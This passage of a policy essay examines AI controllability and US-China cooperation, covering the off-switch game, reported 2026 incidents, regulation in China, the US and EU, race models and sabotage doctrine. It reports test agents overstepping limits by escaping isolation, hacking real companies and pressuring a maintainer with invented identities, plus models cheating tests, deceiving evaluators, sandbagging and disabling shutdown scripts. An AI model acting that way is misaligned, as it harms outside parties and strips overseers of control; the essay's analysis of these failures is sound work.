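Later papers, both critiques and extensions, have mostly examined the human player. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot cannot always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot without uncertainty will not leave its off switch alone. Uncertainty is necessary in that case but not sufficient, as the example of the robot that is 95% sure shows. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its players share the same starting beliefs, which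 is unlikely in practice, and that real interactions between people and machines last many rounds. Repetition could weaken the result, since a robot that learns from every decision has less and less reason to ask the person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named other limits. In their game, the person is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U in another way, it might disable the switch first, then learn U and decide for itself. A robot that is less sure than it should be is also less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which is very large for a frontier agent.

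I find two assumptions harder to grant.

The game assumes that the robot aims to do what is best for the person, but no developer knows how to guarantee that aim in a trained network. For a model rewarded only for passing tests, a person's objection is an obstacle and carries no useful information. The game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth, but when an agent proposes a long piece of code that she cannot follow, she may be guessing. Her error rate is then one half, waiting is worth only 10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1, and even the robot that is 60% sure does better to act without her. Opacity can thus weaken the robot's incentive to accept control, as well as making the switch harder to use well.

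### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had isolated them from the internet and, to measure their full abilities, reduced their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation, broke into parts of the company's own research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* puts the number of agents at 700. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and entered four accounts on other services, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

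The first failure was in directing the agents. No one had told them to attack another company, and some of them noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised before they carried on. OpenAI traced this partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded cheating, and partly to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

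Stopping them took longer than it should have. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, after Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intruder on its own systems and reported it to law enforcement (Gold, 2026, *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers*). OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It delayed some training, tightened its isolation and monitoring, and said it would slow its models' capability growth when safeguards needed time to catch up.

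The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a different sort of failure from the same month. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled safeguards, so nothing had escaped. The activity went on from 25 to 28 July, but the institute ended every run within an hour of an alert.

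Flaws in the exercise partly explain what happened. The testers had not forbidden the agents to use the internet in this way, and an error in the instructions led some agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But other agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the situation, found that the model often justified its actions by concluding, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Rewriting its notes to make clear that the target was a real outsider did not reduce the attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, so an operator who tried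 to correct the model by giving it the facts would have failed.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use. Anthropic said that its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but accepted that the underlying failures were not necessarily confined to cybersecurity. By late October, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also disclosed unintended behaviour by their agents, so the evidence no longer comes only from American laboratories.

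On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relays their accounts of tests in which systems were difficult, and at times impossible, to control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anonymous testimony without measurements is weaker evidence than the published investigations, but Anthropic's last point is hard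 to dispute because a model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage in July.

### Were these ordinary security failures?

Some security specialists see little new here. Henrys reports in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* that Matt Suiche, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Tolmo, said his firm's agents already achieved similar results without the latest models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's powerful AI agents ran amok and hacked multiple services* points to insecure systems, login details that people had left exposed, and safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately switched off. On this view, the usual remedies apply, such as repairing the flaws, restricting access and watching the network. A few commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, though a company gains little by revealing that it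 took weeks to notice what its own agents were doing.

The security view explains how the agents got in, but not why they tried when no one had asked them to. In Anthropic's replays, which started from the same point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. The surroundings were similar, so much of the difference must lie in the models. This is evidence against blaming the incidents on weak security alone. It is also evidence that such attacks are not inevitable, because some models behaved far better than others.

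UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and that researchers must still find out why a model ignored its limits. Better security would probably have prevented both July incidents. But a developer that relies on security alone has to keep finding weaknesses before its models do, and the OpenAI models found some that nobody had known about.

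Premise 2, that people cannot reliably control frontier models, is well supported for directing and correcting them but less so for stopping them. People ended the activity in both July incidents, and neither was a loss of control in the strict sense used in the *International AI Safety Report*. However, Hugging Face and a software maintainer, who had no part in the tests, had to do some of the stopping. The tests also ran without the safeguards in customers' versions, so they cannot be used to estimate how often products on sale fail. This is only mildly reassuring for a rival government, because developers run their most powerful models internally first, sometimes with those safeguards turned off.

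## What governments require on explanation and control

A loan applicant whom a bank turns down has a legal right to a reason in China, the United States and the European Union. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets her demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects her, and reject a decision that a machine made alone. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations require the lender to give its main reasons, whether a person or a computer scored the application. The EU's AI Act of 2024 will entitle her to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, and European data-protection law already gives her a similar right.

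The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case in February 2025. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The bank's false reason would not meet this requirement, but someone would first have to discover that it was false.

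All these duties concern explainability, and legislators did not write them with AI agents that escape human control in mind. The three legal systems differ much more on frontier models.

### China

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They cover companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China, and exempt research that does not reach the public. When officials inspect a company, it must give them technical help and explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its rules for labelling that data, and the mechanism of its algorithm. Companies therefore owe these explanations largely to the state, and the rules require much less than interpretability.

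Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that companies' duties before launch can include security assessments and filing with the regulator, while duties on content and user protection continue afterwards. Under the Measures, a company that finds illegal content must also stop the model from generating it, remove it, correct the model through retraining or similar steps, and report to the authorities. Because illegal content triggers these duties, they are poorly suited to an agent that breaks into another company's computers without writing anything illegal.

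TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, addresses that kind of agent in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It released the framework in Jinan on 14 September, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The framework warns that models may acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their real abilities. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did badly in tests, or broke out of a test into real outside systems. The last case closely resembles OpenAI's July incident, though the passage names no company. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of its progress might exceed people's ability to foresee and control it.

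According to Zhao, the framework asks developers to validate safety during training. But it is guidance, so developers are not legally required to follow it.

However, Chinese guidance can develop into firmer requirements. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that regulators' technical bodies, leading laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei had contributed to the previous version, and suggested that it might become a foundation for later policy. The first version, in 2024, treated loss of control as a future possibility. By May 2026, the regulator and two ministries had included "operational loss of control" in guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the guidelines call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and give users the final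 say over its decisions. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If the standard keeps the substance of the guidelines, developers in China will have a binding duty to make agents interruptible.

### The United States

No general federal law makes an American developer explain a frontier model or show that people can stop it. The most prominent federal text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.)

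Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports. None of these four layers gives the government or the public a right to see the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no standard way of testing, so the six companies' auditors could measure different things.

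CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House added dates in December. The companies are to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

None of this is enforceable in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. A company that missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment, and perhaps the displeasure of an administration that imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June.

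Government testing is voluntary too. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* describes an order of June 2026 under which companies may give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order rules out any licensing scheme and gives companies considerable influence over which models it covers. In August the companies and the White House agreed on a framework for these reviews, but the administration did not make it public (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In a letter published by the American advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked for its release. Because the framework is secret, Chinese officials cannot compare their own tests with the American ones.

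The binding duties come from US states. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Those risks include a model evading its developer's control. Developers must also regularly send the state a summary of their risk assessments for models they use only internally. OpenAI's July incident showed why it matters to cover internal models. New York has passed a comparable law. Illinois requires safety audits and California has created a process for validating auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

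These state laws may not last, so a foreign government would be unwise to treat Californian law as a settled American position. An executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though the task force had filed no lawsuits as of March 2026, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). The White House has also proposed that Congress override state AI laws. In July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed the proposal as not yet enacted.

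### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for how organisations use AI and for the most powerful models.

The first set covers "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring, hiring and running an electricity grid. The supplier must design such a system so that the organisation using it can interpret its output and people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or similar control. The organisation must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

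These duties correspond closely to directing and stopping a system, but they suit a simple machine, such as a bolt sorter, better than a frontier agent. They depend on an attentive person being able to tell when to stop the system, which is doubtful if she cannot follow what the agent is doing.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. On that timetable, the loan applicant will not have the Act's right to an explanation until December 2027.

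Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training content. If training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

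Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand access to a model and its source code, appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and require its withdrawal from the market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. However, a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. Lawyers can therefore dispute how far the Act covers models that a company does not release. The Act applies to models sold in Europe wherever the developer is based, so American and Chinese companies that sell there must follow the same rules.

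### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed oversight that none of these rules provides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. He committed Anthropic to doing this immediately, whatever its competitors did.

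The following month Anthropic gave employee-level access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. The six have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators start with less access, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

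Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, and wants outsiders to examine the material instead. The first results came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions on risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. An official in Beijing who reads the assessment therefore has to take its conclusions largely on trust.

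Chinese regulators can make a company explain its training data and algorithms, but only once it offers a service to the public. METR can observe work long before then, at a company's invitation. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison makes the present arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have state authority and banks cannot choose their regulators. Experts quoted by CNA worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Zhao notes that no Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory, and The Straits Times adds that Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments if they wish.

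*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in November that legislation require embedded evaluators, which would give them some of the authority they lack. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the idea in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but argued that the laboratories had not given evaluators the full access promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. METR's redactions support his argument. A law could settle who chooses the evaluators and what a company may withhold, but the withheld material would be just as useful to a competitor.

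China has a further reason for caution. In his September essay, Amodei proposed slower development together with measures to preserve the American lead, including a ban on chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such a package as well as its safety benefits. If American officials want China to adopt something like embedded evaluation, they will probably have to present it separately from the chip controls.

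### A comparison of 44 documents

To find where the two countries' texts agree, Siddiqui and colleagues read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents line by line in the original languages. They tagged passages by the risk or governance measure they concerned, using a scheme adapted from Georgetown University, and collected 430 quotations. Two of the researchers then independently graded the agreement on each topic as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the material showed different understandings. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how consistently different readers would apply the scheme.

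The two countries agreed strongly on two risks, unreliable systems and users who know too little about the systems they deal with. They also agreed strongly on two measures, using AI to improve safety and bringing companies, experts and officials together. Agreement was moderate on lack of robustness, bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, and interpretability and explainability taken together. It was also moderate on outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarking, model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. The areas of weak agreement included privacy, risk assessments, liability and disclosure of information, even though disclosure is the obvious remedy for users' lack of knowledge.

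American and Chinese requirements on the same topic sometimes differ in ways that are discouraging for cooperation. American documents favoured outside audits, whereas Chinese ones treated them as an option for companies that could not do the work themselves. Both countries evaluated models for knowledge of dangerous chemicals, but a model might pass one country's test and fail the other's. The Americans tested whether a model would make a weapon easier to build, while a Chinese state-linked institute classed hazardous chemicals as prohibited content, alongside gambling and pornography.

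The sample also draws on a different mix of sources for each country. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations but only 22 of the 189 American ones. Another 161 American quotations came from the executive branch, many from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. To a considerable extent, the study therefore compares Chinese companies and ministries with an American administration that has left office. In 2024 the study found much more discussion of models evading human control in American documents than in Chinese ones, but China's Framework 3.0 has since closed much of that gap.

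Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not show how officials apply them, and that dialogue would not necessarily be most valuable in areas of common ground. Readers also cannot tell from shared wording whether a duty is binding, whether anyone enforces it, or whether two governments mean the same thing by a word.

### What "controllable" and "explainable" mean in Chinese documents

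The Chinese word for "controllable", *kěkòng* (可控), often refers to human control of a system. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", and Framework 3.0 repeats the phrase. The framework also warns that unexpected behaviour by models challenges their "operational controllability" and "interruptibility". American and Chinese engineers would understand these terms in much the same way. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry promised to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The promise came in a reply about AI "getting out of control", so "controllable" probably has the same meaning there.

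In industrial policy the same word means independence from foreign suppliers, as in *zìzhǔ kěkòng* (自主可控), "independent and controllable". Xi used the phrase in April 2025 when he called for China to build its own AI hardware and software. The similar phrase *ānquán kěkòng* (安全可控) is harder to interpret, partly because *ānquán* means both "safe" and "secure". In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to raise their share of "secure and controllable" technology to 75% by 2019, and foreign suppliers took this as an instruction to buy Chinese technology. Framework 3.0 uses *ānquán kěkòng* as a guiding principle for AI in general.

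The framework's chapter on the inherent risks of AI lists both models that deceive evaluators and countries that use export controls to cut off chips and software. A Chinese diplomat could argue in good faith that a joint commitment to "safe and controllable" AI obliges Washington to relax those controls, but American negotiators would not think they had agreed to that.

States usually use other terms for their control of content. China's Interim Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and must file their algorithms. Technical discussions also use the word "alignment" to cover content. Framework 3.0 warns that unsuitable training data can upset the alignment of a model's values and even lead it to produce illegal information,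 which in China includes some political speech. A joint test of alignment would have to specify whether it covered obedience to the operator, political content or both.

"Explainable" is also ambiguous because *kějiěshìxìng* (可解释性) can mean either explainability or interpretability, so translators have to choose an English word each time. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms encourage companies to make their rules for ranking and promoting content more transparent and *kějiěshì*, which mostly means telling users how a service works. Framework 3.0 uses the noun to describe a technical weakness in neural networks, whose opaque reasoning makes outputs hard to predict and faults hard to trace. Negotiators could avoid the ambiguity by specifying whether they want a reason for the user or knowledge of the model's internals.

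### Which duties are similar enough to build on

| Duty | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give reasons for a major automated decision | Binding | Binding for credit | Binding under data-protection law; AI Act right to follow |
| Let a person override or stop the system | Guidelines for agents; mandatory standard in draft | No general federal duty | Binding for high-risk uses from December 2027 |
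| Test frontier models for dangerous behaviour | Guidance | Federal testing voluntary; California binds large developers to their published plans | Binding above the compute threshold |
| Obtain an outside assessment | Optional | Promised in the Accord; required in Illinois | The Commission can appoint experts |
| Let the state inspect how a model was trained | Binding for public services | No general federal power | Binding for models on the market |

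The closest match is the duty to give reasons for a decision, but it gives the two governments little basis for cooperation. It protects borrowers and job applicants within one country, and a bank can satisfy it while knowing almost nothing about the model it uses.

A better foundation is the list of behaviours that developers should test for. China's Framework 3.0 names deception of evaluators, resistance to shutdown and escape from test environments. California's law covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe more likely. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, must consider whether a model could evade human oversight or improve itself. American and Chinese experts could agree on definitions of these behaviours and on what counts as failing a test. Each government could then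 apply them through its own institutions, without having to admit the other's inspectors. But a shared definition would at first bind few developers on either side, because the Chinese text is guidance and the American one is state law.

The ability to interrupt an agent is nearly as promising a basis for cooperation. China's guidelines and the EU's Act both require it, and the American companies have promised controls that prevent unauthorised access. That promise would be hard to keep without a way to halt an agent. The governments would need to define interruption precisely, and the definition would need to cover anything the agent has started on other computers.

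Inspection is a poor starting point for cooperation between China and the United States. The Chinese government can question a company about its training, the US government relies on auditors that the companies choose, and the evaluators with the most access cannot publish much of what they see. Until these arrangements converge, each government can learn what the other asks of its developers, but not whether the developers comply.

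## When a shared risk gives rivals a reason to cooperate

An official who calls an AI risk "shared" may mean that the same problem arises in each country, that one country's failure harms the other, or that neither country can remove the risk alone. Only the last two give a government a reason to care what its rival does.

Hallucinations arise separately in each country. A chatbot can invent a drug dose in a Chinese hospital or an American one, but the error hurts nobody abroad, and each government can deal with its own hospitals. The two governments might save some money by sharing what they learn, as they might on road safety, but they do not need to cooperate.

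The Chernobyl accident of 1986 is a classic case of one country's failure harming others. Fallout from the Soviet reactor drifted over Sweden, where workers at a nuclear plant detected it before the Soviet government announced the accident. Sweden's own reactors were sound, but that could not protect it from an accident elsewhere. Similarly, an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in California could reach computers in Shanghai as easily as computers in Texas.

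Neither the United States nor China can remove the risk of terrorist misuse alone. If every American model refuses to help design a pathogen, a terrorist can try a Chinese model of similar ability, and the reverse is also true. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* argues that neither government alone will be able to manage the misuse of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

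Sun Chenghao's list includes risks that are shared in all three senses. Each country faces hallucinations and limited interpretability separately, although poor interpretability can contribute to failures that spread. Loss of control would cross borders, and neither government can keep AI from terrorists on its own. A reader can agree that every risk on the list is real but see a need for joint action on only some of them.

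### A model with two states

Harm that crosses borders may not change what a government should do. A small model shows when it does. Its numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Two states each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. A careful programme never loses control. A fast one loses control with probability p, and both states then suffer a loss L. If only one state goes fast, it gains a lead worth V and the careful state loses D. If both go fast, neither gains a lead and their programmes fail independently, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)², which equals 2p − p². A state can therefore expect

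0 if both are careful

V − pL if it alone is fast

−D − pL if it alone is careful

−(2p − p²)L if both are fast

Against a careful rival, going fast is the better choice if

V > pL

Against a fast rival, it is the better choice if

D > p(1 − p)L

The right-hand side of the second condition is the harm a state adds by joining the race. It includes only the cases where the state's own programme fails and the rival's does not, because L is the same whether one programme fails or both do.

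With V = 10, D = 20 and L = 100, a state can expect the following results:

| p | Both careful | It alone is fast | It alone is careful | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 5 | −25 | −9.75 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −10 | −40 | −36 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −30 | −60 | −64 |

When p is 0.05, going fast is better for each state whatever its rival does. Both go fast and end up with −9.75, although both would prefer 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each state would like an agreement but would gain by breaking it, so each has little reason to trust the other's promise unless somebody can check it or punish a breach.

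When p is 0.2, the lead is no longer worth the risk, so a state does better to stay careful if its rival does. If the rival goes fast, the state does slightly better to go fast too. This is called an assurance game. Neither state gains by cheating on a careful rival, so the two mainly need confidence in each other. If q is the chance that the rival goes fast, caution is worth −40q and speed is worth −10(1 − q) − 36q. Caution is better as long as q is below 10/14, or about 71%. When the risk is lower, with p at 0.12, the state needs far more reassurance and should stay careful only if q is below about 17%.

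When p is 0.4, caution is better whatever the rival does. Both states hold back out of self-interest, and an agreement would add nothing.

With these values, the game is an assurance game when the risk is between 0.1 and about 0.28. It is one again above about 0.72, because the rival's programme is then so likely to end in disaster that a second fast programme adds little danger. A state that fears falling behind enough, with D above 25, would follow a racing rival at any level of risk, because p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter.

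*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as this kind of game, a trust dilemma in which informed and rational states race only if they believe that others will. It also connects V with p, because superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if the AI's abilities grew extremely fast, which is when loss of control is most likely in theory. If so, a government cannot consistently expect both an enormous prize and a negligible danger. The argument is weaker for a government that expects a modest lead at a modest risk.

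*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two states, one of which may be ahead of the other, and finds four possible situations. Both states may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear being the only one to do so. In the fourth, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* calls Subversion, the leader pauses and the state behind rushes to catch up.

### Different beliefs and better control

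Now suppose that one state believes p is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.05. The less worried state goes fast whatever its rival does. If the more worried state knows this, it expects a payoff of −40 if it is careful and −36 if it goes fast, so it goes fast too, despite its concern. If the more worried state believed p was 0.4, it would stay careful and let its rival take the lead.

The worried state might therefore do better to start by sharing evidence than by proposing a treaty. If it could raise the rival's estimate of the risk from 0.05 to 0.2, a race that looked unavoidable would become an assurance game. But a government has good reason to be suspicious when a competitor warns it to slow down.

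Better control of AI can weaken the reason to cooperate before it makes cooperation unnecessary. Suppose researchers make fast programmes safer, and p falls from 0.2 to 0.05. If the two states were already racing, each one's expected loss falls from 36 to 9.75. But if they were holding back, each now gains by going fast, and when both do, each one's expected loss rises from 0 to 9.75. They also have less to gain from an agreement, since mutual restraint now spares each an expected loss of 9.75 instead of 36. If p fell to 0.001, each state's expected loss from two fast programmes would be only 0.2, and few people would care whether there was an agreement.

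This is a poor reason to do less safety research, because nobody can count on the states to hold back in the meantime. But it suggests that the two governments may reach an agreement more easily while their systems still frighten them.

A choice between "careful" and "fast" is crude. Amodei argued in November that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train, examine and release their systems, and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. An older model accounts for this by letting each competitor choose how much care to take.

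### Racing with a narrow lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

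A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

The result depends on what the teams know about one another. With two teams and μ = 1.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

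| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 30% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster in every case, while more competitors usually increase it. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is at least 70% whatever the teams know. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves.

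A team that knows nothing has to choose its precautions for an average race. Once every team's capability is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is, and it cuts its safety to

s = (gap between the top two teams) ÷ e

until s reaches its maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3, and there is a 70% chance of disaster. A large gap would let the leader be as careful as it liked, but the danger from close races outweighs this benefit.

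The result from Armstrong and colleagues suggests that two governments might make a close race more reckless by telling each other how capable their best models are. But the result covers only information about capability, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. Information about precautions can have the opposite effect, because in the assurance game a state that learns its rival is being careful has reason to be careful too. So the two governments could gain more from describing their safeguards than from comparing their models' scores.

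The formula is also relevant to American export controls. By holding China back, the controls may widen the gap, which would give American companies more time for safety, but they may also raise enmity. With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.8. If the gap grows to 0.6 but enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.6, so the leader takes less care despite being further ahead.

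### Sabotage as an alternative

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang accept that one state's loss of control would endanger all the others, but they expect this danger to lead to threats. They reason that a rival pursuing superintelligence may lose control of it and harm everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone, so other states will sabotage the project before either happens.

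Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks could begin with spying and move on to secretly corrupting the training data or the weights. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, in the extreme case, missile strikes. A state could bury its data centre to protect it, but construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers and can work without lengthy treaty negotiations.

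In the two-state model, the threat of sabotage deters a state only if a failed attempt is costly. Suppose the rival sabotages a lone fast programme with probability k. In that event the programme produces neither a lead nor a disaster, so going fast is worth (1 − k)(V − pL), which is still positive whenever V is greater than pL. If the state also loses C when its project fails, through wasted investment or further retaliation, going fast is worth

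(1 − k)(V − pL) − kC

When p is 0.05 and C is 10, the threat works once k is above one third, so the rival must be able to find and disrupt such projects fairly reliably.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the fear of losing control to restrain governments on its own. They cite the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. To be as cautious as Compton, a state in the model with V still at 10 would have to set L above 3.3 million.

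Hendrycks and colleagues are equally doubtful about a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret because nobody could verify a treaty. Yet their own scheme requires a good deal of cooperation. Rivals would have to make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and formally agree not to fortify them. They also hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections.

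A government would also need to know which project to attack. The New Indian Express points out that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that nobody could miss, but under MAIM it has to strike first, based on a guess about what a training run will produce, which even the developer may not know.

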